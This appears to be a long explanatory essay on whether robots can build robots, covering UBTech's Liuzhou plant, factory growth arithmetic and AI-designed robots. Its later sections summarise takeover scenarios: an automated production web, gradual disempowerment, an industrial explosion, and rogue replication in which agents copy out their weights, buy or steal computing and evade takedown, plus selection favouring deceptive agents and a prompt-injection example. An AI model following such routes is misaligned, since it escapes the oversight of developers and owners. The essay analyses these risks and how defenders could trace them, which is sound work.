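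The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's report *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* attributes much of the precision assembly to this special equipment and to human workers. The Latvian news site MixNews points out that UBTech has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do on their own. People with trolleys could probably keep the line supplied without the Cruzr robots. Running the line without the screw-tightening stations would be much harder, though few people would call those stations robots building robots.

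### One robot every ten minutes

Ten minutes is the planned interval between one finished robot and the next. It isn't the time needed to build a robot, because many robots are in the factory at once, each at a different stage. The two times are related by a simple rule:

robots in progress = time each robot spends in the factory / interval between finished robots

Global Times reports that every robot goes through more than four hours of testing. At a rate of one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 robots must be in testing at any moment. If assembly took another eight hours, which is only a guess, 48 more would be being assembled.

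Making 10,000 robots a year is less ambitious than making one every ten minutes. At the ten-minute pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. A plant running at that pace day and night would make more than 52,000 a year.

UBTech would struggle to sell that many. It sold 1,079 full-size humanoid robots in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), and 921 in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). The Liuzhou plant could build those 921 in 19 shifts if it ran as planned. In a post included in NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes*, UBTech celebrated going from 1,000 to 10,000 units in less than nine months. Given these sales, the 10,000 must refer to what the plant could make in a year.

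### How well the robots work

In January 2026, Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, said that the company's latest Walker S2 robots were 30 to 50% as productive as human workers, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality (The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026). In a short comment titled *UBTech*, MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, takes this as a sign that humanoid robots are still at an early stage.

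The figure had not improved by October, when a guide at UBTech's showroom put it at 30 to 40%, according to 최 in *화웨이 잠시 비켜! 선전의 새 간판기업 유비테크*. The guide expected the robots to come close to human productivity in three to five years. MERICS reports that UBTech's target is 80% by 2027. None of these numbers comes with a published test. They are also only a rough guide to the work in Liuzhou, because they describe the Walker, and the robots that move parts there are Cruzrs.

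A slow robot may still be worth having because it can work longer than a person. UBTech says its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes. If the robot worked at 40% of human speed for 24 hours, it would do as much as a person does in 9.6 hours, which is more than one shift. At 30%, it would do 7.2 hours' worth.

Breakdowns and the need for human help would lower these figures, and UBTech has published little about either. Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm* reports that a research system for unloading goods succeeded in 75% of laboratory attempts. If a person has to step in for one box in four, the robot's long working hours are less of an advantage.

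### Foshan and Munich

A production line in Foshan, built by the robot company Leju and the equipment maker Dongfang Precision, has a stronger claim to automated assembly. People's Daily Online's *Automated humanoids production line in place* reports that machines carry out 92% of the key processes, including some assembly guided by cameras and force sensors. But the percentage is hard to interpret without a list of the key processes. The machines are mostly specialised equipment and driverless carts, so even a figure of 100% would not mean that humanoid robots were building more of their own kind.

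The Foshan line has the same planned capacity as the Liuzhou line, over 10,000 robots a year, although it finishes only one every 30 minutes. To build 10,000, it would have to run for 5,000 hours a year, or nearly 14 hours every day. It is therefore hard to judge a line by its yearly capacity unless the company also gives the line's working hours.

In Europe, the German company Agile Robots makes robot arms and a humanoid called Agile ONE in Munich. Koetsier (2026), in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*, describes production lines on which robots assemble other robots, while people do the most difficult work, which is building the hands and doing the final assembly. Munich's robots may be closer to the slogan than Liuzhou's, since they put parts together as well as carrying them.

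| Factory | Reported pace or output | What machines do | What people do | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBTech, Liuzhou | One robot every 10 minutes; over 10,000 a year planned | Move parts; help with assembly, screws and testing | Work beside the robots, including in assembly | UBTech, repeated by state media |
| Leju and Dongfang, Foshan | One every 30 minutes; over 10,000 a year planned | 92% of "key processes" | The remaining processes, at least | State media |
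| Agile Robots, Munich | Thousands of units in 2026, as a company target | Assemble parts of other robots | Hands and final assembly | Largely the company, through a journalist |

The companies are also competing on production speed. HK01's *優必選工廠每10分鐘落線一台機械人 深圳衝刺｢人形機械人｣第一城* dates the Foshan line to March 2026 and reports that another manufacturer, EngineAI, began finishing a robot every 15 minutes in May. Humanoids are still a small part of the industry. According to MERICS, China made 12,800 humanoids and 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, most of the latter fixed, single-purpose machines.

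### The parts a factory cannot make

Even with nobody on the factory floor, a plant like Liuzhou would depend on people elsewhere for most of its parts. Pang Jianxin, a vice president of UBTech, told Global Times that without China's suppliers, it would be extremely difficult to mass-produce complex components at a competitive cost. Those suppliers make motors, gearboxes, bearings, batteries and sensors. Liuzhou mainly does assembly, so its closure (the share of its needs that it can supply itself) is probably low.

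Company figures can make closure look higher than it is. When UBTech launched its Walker S3 in November 2026, it said that over 93% of the robot's supply chain was domestic, according to IT之家's *优必选发布全新一代工业人形机器人 Walker S3，供应链全链条国产化率超 93%*. This figure covers all of China, so a factory with no closure of its own could reach 100% by buying every part from other companies in the country.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team at Santa Clara University designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. Von Neumann had imagined his constructor's parts floating around it, but the NASA team had to find a source for each part. The team's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), describes how solar cells would supply the power, machines would dig up lunar soil, and a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials. Robots would then cast most of the parts from metal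 or molten rock.

Computer chips were the hardest part to make on the Moon. The team sketched a way to make them there but thought sending them from Earth might be more practical. It called such imports "vitamins", after the substances that animals need in tiny amounts but can't make themselves. Growth also depended heavily on chlorine, which the chemical plant needed to extract aluminium and which is very rare in lunar soil. The chips and the chlorine each made up a tiny fraction of the factory's weight.

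Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes and can make 95 tonnes of a second factory in a year, so its closure is 95% by weight. The other five tonnes, bought from outside, are 3.5 tonnes of motors, 1.4 tonnes of bearings and 0.1 tonnes of chips. If suppliers can deliver any amount of these parts, every factory builds another each year and the number of factories doubles annually. If suppliers can deliver only enough parts for three factories a year, the number soon grows by only three a year.

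| Year | Factories with unlimited imports | Factories with imports for three a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 28 |

With N factories, the number of new ones in a year is

new factories = the smallest of N, s₁/a₁, s₂/a₂, s₃/a₃

Here s₁ is the yearly supply of motors and a₁ is the amount one factory needs. The other two pairs give the same quantities for bearings and chips. The scarcest part sets the limit, even if it weighs very little.

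If the factories learn to make their own motors and bearings, closure rises to 99.9%, but if there are still only enough chips for three factories a year, there are still 28 factories in year ten. If the factories instead started buying their steel frames from a supplier with plenty to spare, closure would fall sharply but growth would not slow. Closure by weight is therefore a poor guide to how fast a system can grow.

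Several companies together can use robots to make more of a robot's parts than one company can alone. Texas Instruments, a chipmaker, has bought UBTech's Walker S2 robots for its factories, and UBTech uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. MERICS describes this as a potential reciprocal supply chain. If it develops, robots will help to make chips for more robots, much as Butler imagined different machines breeding the different parts of a new one. The supply chain would still need chipmaking equipment and people to run it.

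### How fast such a factory could double

Suppose that parts are plentiful and a factory turns some of its output into more factory. It produces goods worth y times its own value each year and reinvests a share f of them, while a share d of the factory wears out. Its growth rate is then fy − d, and if this is above zero, the time it takes to double is

T = ln 2 / (fy − d)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. A factory that produces half its own value each year, reinvests everything and loses a tenth to wear grows by 40% a year, compounding continuously, and doubles in 1.7 years. If it reinvests only half its output, growth drops to 15% and doubling takes 4.6 years. Building time slows it further. If each investment takes a year to start producing, the first factory needs about two and a half years to double. The forecasts of an industrial explosion in the next section depend on how large this growth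 rate could become.

The formula assumes that the factory makes the things it consists of, or can trade for them. The Liuzhou factory makes robots, but it also consists of a building, turning tables, tightening stations and an automated warehouse. If UBTech kept all 10,000 robots made in a year, it would have more robots to carry boxes but not the rest of a second factory. It could instead sell the robots and buy a factory with the profit, but it hasn't made a profit yet. Kiến Thức reports a loss of 338.8 million yuan in the first half of 2026.

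Output can also double quickly for reasons unrelated to reproduction. PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of small home robots, raised its assembly capacity from 10 robots a day to 240 in 37 days, according to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026). Its capacity doubled about every eight days, far faster than any proposed self-copying factory would. A company can expand its assembly this quickly by adding equipment, staff and parts that already exist, but the pace can't last once those run short.

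PrimeBOT's figures are also hard to reconcile. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports the company's claim that its total output rose from 5,000 to 10,000 in 14 days. That requires 357 robots a day, about 50% more than the reported capacity of 240. The 240 figure may cover only one production line, or the company may be counting differently.

### AI that designs or programs robots

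AI systems have begun to write parts of the specifications that factories need to build robots, covering both the robots' software and their bodies.

In *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), Peter Burke, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, had AI models write all the code for a drone's command and control station. This program lets a person follow the drone on a map, plan its route and send it instructions. It ran on a small computer aboard the drone, so the operator needed only a web browser, and it worked in simulation and on a real flight.

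Burke reports that the job took about 100 hours of his time over two and a half weeks and produced roughly 10,000 lines of code. He and his students had spent four years on an earlier system of a similar kind. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage a little, because Burke already knew from the first project what such a system needed. The models also had trouble once the program became too long for them to process at once, though newer models can handle far more code. Existing autopilot software still kept the drone level in the air, so "brain" overstates what the models built.

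*Text2Robot* (2024), by Ringel, Charlick and colleagues at Duke University, deals with bodies. A user describes a four-legged robot in words, and the system turns the description into a walking machine:

1. A generative model produces a three-dimensional shape from the text within minutes.
2. A program divides the shape into a body and legs, and makes room for real motors and electronics.
3. The system tries many variations in simulation, changing the body and training its controller together.
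4. People print the parts of the best design, add the motors and electronics, and assemble the robot.

The system can produce a walking robot within a day. The printed robots also walked outside the simulation, which matters because a body that works in simulation may be too weak in reality, or impossible to assemble. But the AI designed only the parts that are easy to make. The motors and chips came from a supplier, so a lab that wanted a thousand of these robots would face the same limit as the factory in the example.

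*Text2Robot* produces the robot's shape with an image-like generator, not a language model. In *How can LLMs transform the robotic design process?* (2023), Stella, Della Santina and Hughes discussed a farm robot with a language model, ChatGPT. Its suggestions included tomatoes as the crop to harvest and a soft material for the gripper. The researchers then built the gripper and used it to pick tomatoes. ChatGPT helped decide what the robot was for, which *Text2Robot* does not do, but the researchers could turn down any suggestion, and they did the engineering.

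### Who places the orders

Managers at other companies decide whether to order UBTech's robots, and they do not always decide very carefully. In a November 2025 press release, *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery* (AAP), UBTech reported orders worth more than 800 million yuan for its Walker series. Airbus agreed in 2026 to buy Walker S2 robots for early tests in aircraft assembly. In the Financial Times interview carried by The Irish Times, Tam said that manufacturers were racing to order the robots to avoid losing out to competitors, even though the robots were slower than people.

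People also decide how many robots to build before anyone has ordered them. Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* reports that UBTech and C&D, a supply-chain and property company, have set up a joint venture that aims to sell at least 10,000 humanoid robots by 2030. The Liuzhou plant could make that many in a year, so the venture would use only a fraction of its capacity. If demand stays at this level, managers will have to leave the line idle much of the time.

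Inside the plant, a system called Yanshee MOM, developed by UBTech and Siemens, schedules the work, sends parts to the right station and records what happens to each robot. When it sends a Cruzr to fetch components, software is directing one robot to help build another. This resembles the program in the first section that starts a support agent whenever fifty customers are waiting. The software influences when each robot is built, within a production plan that people have set.

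The system would be more fully a commissioner if it detected that parts were arriving late and ordered another Cruzr for the factory without asking a manager. To do this, it would need permission to spend UBTech's money rather than a more capable robot. Gasgoo and Global Times list scheduling, deliveries and monitoring among the system's tasks, but not buying robots.

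## Scenarios of an economy in which machines order machines

If UBTech let its scheduling software buy robots and the plant became more profitable, its competitors would have a reason to copy the arrangement. Several writers have described what could happen once most companies had done so, and some of their scenarios end in human extinction. The scenarios are all forecasts or thought experiments, and they differ in how fast events unfold and whether any machine has to disobey anyone.

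Splitting a scenario into premises helps show where it might fail and makes it harder to mistake a detailed story for a likely one. If each of five premises has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33%.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told four versions of one story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the basic version, software that advises managers becomes good enough to direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the "production web", and it eventually needs nothing from companies outside it.

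For a long time the results look good. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and customers get cheap goods, so nobody can easily show a court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down.

| Version | What orders new machines or software | Why people can't stop it |
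|---|---|---|
| 1a, management first | Software that runs companies | Companies switch to digital currencies, leaving auditors without a paper trail |
| 1b, engineering first | Software that decides what to build next and instructs coding assistants | As in 1a |
| 1c, banks adapt | As in 1a | Countries with loose rules grow faster, and a shutdown would mean civil war |
| 1d, the fast version | Automated organisations trading on a blockchain | Their facilities are well defended before governments can coordinate |

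Critch varies the details to show that they matter less than the competition behind them. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which arrives no matter who leads, even if one person wanders off for a while. If he is right, switching off one company's software would achieve little, because a competitor would take over its business.

The fast version is much harder to believe than the others. By its second year, automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories that build factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and starts five more every day until it runs out of resources. Without that limit, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Critch takes no position on how fast the story could really happen, and the slower versions don't depend on this one.

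### Losing influence without any disobedience

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why people might lose control even if every AI system did what its user asked. The economy mostly serves people today because it depends on their work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

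If AI systems did most of the work, this dependence would weaken everywhere at once. Companies might also let these systems choose investments and suppliers. A system asked to find the cheapest reliable supplier could choose an automated factory, whose software could then order more machines to meet the demand. Neither system would have broken a rule, but together they would have moved money and decisions away from people.

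Together, the two accounts give a route with six premises:

1. AI systems come to do most work, including management, better or more cheaply than people.
2. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to companies that don't.
3. Automated companies increasingly buy from and build for one another, and need fewer human workers and customers.
4. People's wages, purchases and votes lose influence as companies and governments stop depending on them.
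5. Owners and governments fail to reverse this while they still can.
6. The companies use up land, water or other resources that people need to live.

The fifth premise looks weakest. Owners keep the legal right to replace a company's software or close the company, and governments shut factories for far smaller reasons than human extinction. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, such as organised opposition. He expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, because people act on what they think is coming. OpenAI's shutdown of its training service in July 2026 was a small example of feedback that slows the problem.

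Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why the usual remedies might fail. If a government taxes automated companies and pays every citizen an income, people can buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them for taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the rules. These arguments show only that opposition could fail, not that it probably would.

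Another objection is that a company whose software did what shareholders wanted would go on paying them. Competition gives it little reason to stop. Suppose two companies start at the same size and grow in proportion to the share of profit they reinvest. One reinvests everything, and the other pays 5% to people. When the first has grown 1,000-fold, the second has grown

1,000^0.95 ≈ 708-fold

The company that pays people is still about 71% as large as its competitor, after enormous growth.

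Critch answered this objection by arguing that owners would lose control because checking decisions causes delay. When a board meets its automated chief executive to check its decisions, the company slows down, so the board tells the software to act without checking, while wishing that other boards would stop doing the same. If waiting for approval halved a company's growth rate, the company would grow only 32-fold in the time its competitor grew 1,000-fold. Companies could therefore easily afford to pay people, but may lose too much growth by waiting for their approval. This makes wealthy owners with little influence more plausible than starving ones, which supports the fourth premise better than the sixth. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment.

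Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) challenges the second premise. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it. They also expect much human work to shift towards supervising AI. So far the evidence is mixed. Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude quickly, but a software laboratory is an unusually easy place to adopt coding agents.

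*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Testing one model at a time would therefore miss most of it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. The researchers also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

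The first commissioner is easiest to identify in Critch's engineering version, where a program decides what to build next and instructs the coding assistants. People give general permission for this when they let software run the company. They stop approving particular orders at the second premise, when boards stop checking decisions in order to keep up. They can withdraw the general permission for longer. In version 1c, they lose that power when governments can no longer shut the companies down without a war.

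In 2021, Critch personally estimated at least a 10% chance that competition of this general kind would cause human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system. Other researchers in the same discussion thought that AI systems loyal to their owners would warn them in time.

### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar start from the physical economy in *The industrial explosion* (2025). They ask what would happen to factories once AI could do the thinking that industry needs. Their route has three stages: AI directs human workers, robots replace the workers, and eventually very small machines build things with atomic precision. As a route to catastrophe, it needs five premises:

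1. AI can do nearly all of industry's thinking work, from design to management.
2. By directing human workers, AI raises physical output tenfold within a few years.
3. Robots and other machines replace those workers, and factories can then build complete new factories.
4. Each generation of factories builds the next one faster.
5. Whoever controls the fastest-growing factories can overpower everyone else.

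In the first stage, an untrained worker might wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI system explains how to install a pump. A tenfold rise in output over five years would mean growth of about 58% a year. If the best workers produced three times as much as the average, bringing everyone up to their level would triple output, and the remaining factor of 3.3 would have to come from better organisation, better machines or longer hours. A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that AI direction could achieve more than Davidson and Hadshar assume if the best workers are many times better than average. AI direction would help most in jobs where skill limits output, and less where workers are waiting for a machine or a delivery.

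For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the machinery could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits natural resources would set. The growth formula for the self-copying factory shows how demanding these rates are. The table is for a factory that reinvests all its output and loses a tenth of its value to wear each year.

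| Doubling time | Yearly output needed, as a multiple of the factory's own value | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.24 | 1.15-fold |
| 1 year | 0.79 | 2-fold |
| 1 month | 8.4 | 4,096-fold |
| 1 week | 36 | 4.5 quadrillion-fold |

A yearly doubling is demanding but easy to imagine for some kinds of equipment. A weekly doubling would require a factory to produce its own value about every ten days. One tonne of such machinery would become 4.5 quadrillion tonnes in a year, so a shortage of materials, energy or space would stop the growth much sooner.

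Davidson and Hadshar support the fastest rates partly by pointing to organisms that reproduce within days. One reader asked why evolution should set the limit, since engineers might find faster designs. They might, but organisms copy themselves from common materials in their surroundings. Their example shows that fast copying is possible, but not that a chip factory could copy itself that fast.

The third premise is the furthest from present practice. The Liuzhou plant still relies on human workers and outside suppliers. Even if final assembly needed no human labour, mines, chip plants and machine-tool makers would still depend on skilled work. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says the pace of progress will depend on high-quality training data and on combining AI models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. AI can generate many gripper designs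 quickly, but people or machines still have to test which ones work.

*Toward deep automation* accepts that machines making machines will greatly expand production, but rejects the idea of hordes of robots building more robots. It calls the idea of humanoids simply replacing factory workers cartoonish. The specialised assembly stations at Liuzhou fit this view. The view also removes one obstacle to the industrial explosion, because factories may not need robots with human-like hands. Chips, bearings and other hard-to-make parts would still be scarce.

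Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. The argument has some merit, because a robot adds labour that can make more robots, while better software may need ever more research for each further gain. But software can be copied in seconds, and a stronger tendency to keep growing doesn't mean that growth will start soon or be fast.

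They also suggest that authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage, and could win the industrial race after losing the race to build the most capable AI. One possible reason is that the growth rates in the table require a country to put all of its factories' output into more factories and none into homes or cars. If people received half the output, a factory would need to produce 1.59 times its own value each year to double in a year, instead of 0.79. A government that can overrule consumers would find it easier to reinvest all the output, so that the lower figure would be enough.

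The AI system that directs human workers becomes the first commissioner here when it orders them to build a robot without waiting for a manager's approval. After that, people no longer approve individual machines, and by the third premise they don't build them either. A president or chief executive could still hold overall authority, ordering the expansion, keeping the power to stop it and using the factories against other people. The fifth premise requires machines to escape human control only if the danger comes from the factories' software rather than their owners.

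### Rogue replication

METR's rogue replication threat model, published in 2024, concerns agents that spread without anyone's permission. They would not need their own factories, because they could rent, buy or steal computers that already exist. METR found no decisive barrier to this, but was unsure how important the threat would turn out to be. The route can be set out as follows:

1. Agents get beyond their developer's control, because someone steals or publishes a model's weights or because a model copies them out itself.
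2. The agents earn or steal enough to keep running.
3. They launch copies faster than other people can take them down.
4. They hide or spread out well enough to survive a determined search.
5. The population becomes large enough to do serious harm.

*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, an offshoot of the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, gives figures for a similar scenario. The first rogue agents appear in mid-2026 after a developer releases a capable open model, and there are about 100,000 by November. Of these, 70% try to make money, 20% engage in cyberwarfare, 3% have destructive aims and the rest pursue other goals. In early 2027 a better model leaks and replaces most of the earlier agents, and the population grows to about a million.

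Growing from 100 agents to 100,000 in four months would require doubling about every 12 days. None of the known cases, including Spore.fun, comes close to that rate. A hidden population could exist, but it would have to pay for its computing.

At $2 an hour each, 100,000 instances would cost about $1.75 billion a year and a million would cost $17.5 billion. Several instances can share the same processors. If twenty shared each set, 100,000 instances might cost around $90 million a year, which a large criminal business could plausibly afford. In the discussion of the *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a commenter argues that a model with roughly human ability at many tasks would be too large for the rogue population to exceed a few million instances.

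Whether the third premise holds depends on how long agents last before someone stops them. In the earlier blogging example, an earning life of 20 weeks gave a reproduction number of 1.6. If hosting companies and police cut that life to 12 weeks on average,

R = 1.6 × 12 / 20 = 0.96

and the line would eventually die out. Defenders would not have to find every agent. They would only have to find them early enough on average, using payment records, abuse reports or the same models that the rogue agents run on.

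Stolen computing changes this result. If the agents paid nothing to run, each would keep its whole income of $200 a week and would need to last only two weeks to pay for a $400 child, so defenders would have to act much faster. Theft of computing therefore matters more than honest income in judging the threat, although it also gives the owner a reason to look for the thief.

Defenders have large advantages at the start. They own most of the computers, can legally call on banks and courts, and can use models that nobody has leaked. One commenter on the timeline suggests that laboratories would have a stronger model examine each new open release and would lobby against any that failed. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent meant to be more independent, with a public blockchain checking its identity at every step, but whoever runs its host computer can still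 halt or seize it. A population of agents spread over many countries would be harder to deal with, because defenders would have to cooperate while the agents could use the least cooperative host.

The first commissioner is the first agent that launches another after leaving its developer's control. If it copied itself out, authorisation is missing from the start. If a criminal launched it, a person ordered it but had no right to do so. If a developer published the weights and someone lawfully launched an agent, that person's permission covers the first agent and may cover a few copies. It does not cover copies that the person never allowed, or copies that the agents launch after being ordered to stop.

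### Selection among variants

Machines can multiply by any of these routes without wanting to. If agents vary, pass their differences on and leave different numbers of successors, the kinds that leave more will make up a growing share of the population, whatever their designers intended. AI systems that meet these conditions are sometimes called evolvable AI.

A small advantage can be enough. Suppose 1% of agents leave 1.6 successors each and the other 99% leave 1.5. After n generations, the ratio of the faster-spreading kind to the slower one is

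(1/99) × (1.6/1.5)ⁿ

The faster kind becomes the majority after about 71 generations. That takes a little over 16 months if a generation lasts a week, or about ten weeks if it lasts a day. The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same and that nobody intervenes.

Which systems spread depends on who or what selects them. Suzuki describes an experiment by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami in which a program on the Ethereum blockchain paid for its own copies by selling digital tokens of its changing appearance, so people's purchases determined which variants could reproduce. Among agents that supported themselves by fraud, the better deceivers would leave more copies. In the production web, companies would copy the management software that made the most money, perhaps without noticing what other traits it had.

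The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that uncooperative systems will probably spread better than cooperative ones. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats this as an open question and gives neither kind an advantage in its central estimate. Its model divides the work AIs do to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct the next generation, while uncooperative work makes this harder, and each tends to produce more of its own kind.

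Even with equal spreading, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of the total in the central estimate, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. The reason is that developers sometimes produce uncooperative systems by accident. A much simpler version shows how this works. Suppose that in each generation a share a of cooperative work turns uncooperative, and developers correct a share b of uncooperative work. The uncooperative share settles at

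p = a / (a + b)

If a is 2% and b is 6%, values chosen to match EleutherAI's result, p is 25%. Halving the accidents lowers p to 14%. In the full model, the same change lowers the share to just under 10%, probably because uncooperative systems there also weaken the checks on them, so having fewer makes correction easier. Making uncooperative systems spread about 30% less effectively would have a similar effect.

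Several inputs to EleutherAI's model are rough guesses, so its figures are best read as a guide to what matters. The model treats all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, which EleutherAI says is not true today. The uncooperative pool stays small if only a fraction of misbehaviour ever reproduces, but the danger could be much greater than the average suggests if a few kinds spread unusually well. EleutherAI therefore wants researchers to estimate a reproduction number for each way uncooperative behaviour can spread, including copying, poisoned training data and inheritance from one model to its successor.

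## What evidence would show that a machine placed the order

Estimating an agent's reproduction number requires knowing which other agents it launched. A simulation records this automatically, but in real cases an investigator usually starts with an unexplained agent and works backwards.

Suppose a small travel company finds that a program on a rented server is answering its customers' emails. No one on the staff remembers starting it. The company also runs a purchasing agent with a payment card and permission to rent servers, so the staff suspect that the agent launched the program.

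### Three things to prove

To show that a machine placed the order on its own, the company has to establish that the program is a new agent, that the purchasing agent specified or ordered it, and that no person authorised it.

The new agent's existence is usually the easiest part to prove. The emails show that something is running, but a simple script can send emails too. An agent's later actions depend on the results of its earlier ones. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research nonprofit Transluce, describes such a pattern in web records from March 6, 2026. Something was trying to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. When a plain request failed, it tried a tool that extracts the text of web pages. When that failed too, it put a small program inside a web address. A script that fetches the same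 page every hour wouldn't do that. A determined person might, but the same technique appeared in thousands of requests from mid-April, which makes a person less likely. The company would also have to check that the email program is new, since someone may have moved an old agent to a different server.

To show that the purchasing agent ordered the program, the company needs evidence linking the two, such as a launch request that came just before the program started and contained the program's instructions.

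Lack of authorisation is the hardest to prove. A single message from a manager saying "get some help with the inbox" might be enough to disprove it. The company would have to rule out every occasion on which someone could have given permission, including unrecorded conversations. Standing permission counts too, and an employee who regrets giving it has a reason to say they don't remember doing so.

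The company also cannot conclude that an agent was unauthorised just because it works independently. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes an attack in which the AI framework adapted and corrected its own mistakes partway through, but the researchers still suspected that Chinese hackers were running it.

### What each record can show

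| Record | What it can show | Innocent explanation | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and logs | The launch request, its time and its wording | A person wrote the instruction or used the agent's account | Whoever runs the harness, and sometimes the model's provider |
| Credentials and new accounts | Which account made a request | Someone else had the key, or chose a misleading name | The service that issued the key or opened the account |
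| Payments | Money moving from the suspected parent to the new agent | The owner made the payment or set up a regular one | Banks and card companies, or anyone if the blockchain is public |
| Purchases of computing time | When a server started and which account rented it | A scheduled job or a scaling rule started it | The hosting company |
| Orders for parts and deliveries | What someone bought and where it went | A manager approved the order, or the parts were spares | Sellers, delivery companies and the recipient |
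| Likeness in code, weights or behaviour | A common origin | Both agents came from the same public source | Anyone with copies of both, or with access to test them |

The harness's log is usually the most informative of these records because it can contain the order itself. But it may not show where the idea came from. If the purchasing agent read a web page with a hidden instruction to launch a helper, a trick known as prompt injection, the agent placed the order but a stranger helped specify the result. Outsiders may also struggle to get access to the log. Redwood Research explains that investigators had to work on OpenAI's premises to study the Hugging Face attack. The attackers in Taiwan used open-source models, which people can run on their own computers, so there may be no AI company with a log to hand over.

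Credentials identify an account, not the system using it. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a security test. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), it got into one by guessing passwords and into the other two with login details from a public repository. The companies' login records may have looked as though authorised users had signed in.

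Payment and hosting records are useful because outside companies keep them, which makes them harder for an agent to alter than its own log. If the purchasing agent's card paid for the server one minute after a launch request, the two records support each other. The time of day is weaker evidence, since a charge at 2:15 in the morning could also come from a scheduled script.

The mix of parts in an order can help show whether they are for repairing a robot or building a new one. A company repairing a robot might order one motor. If its purchasing agent orders twelve motors, a controller, a battery and a frame, and the design for a new robot calls for exactly those parts, the order is less likely to be for spares. A manager could still have approved the whole order.

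Similarities between agents are easy to overrate as evidence. Two Automatons share nearly all their code because anyone can download it, and two agents on the same model will behave alike in many ways. Even identical weights show very little if the developer has published them. Rare details that both share are better evidence. If the purchasing agent's private notes misspell a hotel's name, and the email program's instructions contain the same misspelling, one probably drew on the other. A person could have copied the notes, though, so the company would still need a record of who wrote the instructions.

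### How much a record should count

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives a way to weigh a record against its innocent explanations. In odds form,

odds after the record = odds before × P(record | the machine launched it) / P(record | a person did)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a record is equally likely to turn up whether or not a machine placed the order, the ratio is 1 and the record doesn't change the odds, however suspicious it looks.

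Suppose that of the unexplained agents that companies like this one find, other agents launched one in ten and forgetful employees launched the rest (these numbers are invented). The investigators then find a launch request in the purchasing agent's log, and the hosting company confirms that the request to rent the server came from the purchasing agent's machine.

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Chance if the agent launched it | Chance if a person did | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
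|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Launch request in the agent's log | 90% | 3% | 30 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| Hosting company's record, given the log entry | 80% | 10% | 8 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

The 3% allows for the possibility that an employee tested the launch function from the agent's account. The starting odds matter as much as the records. If agents had launched only one in a thousand such programs, the same two records would raise the probability to 19%.

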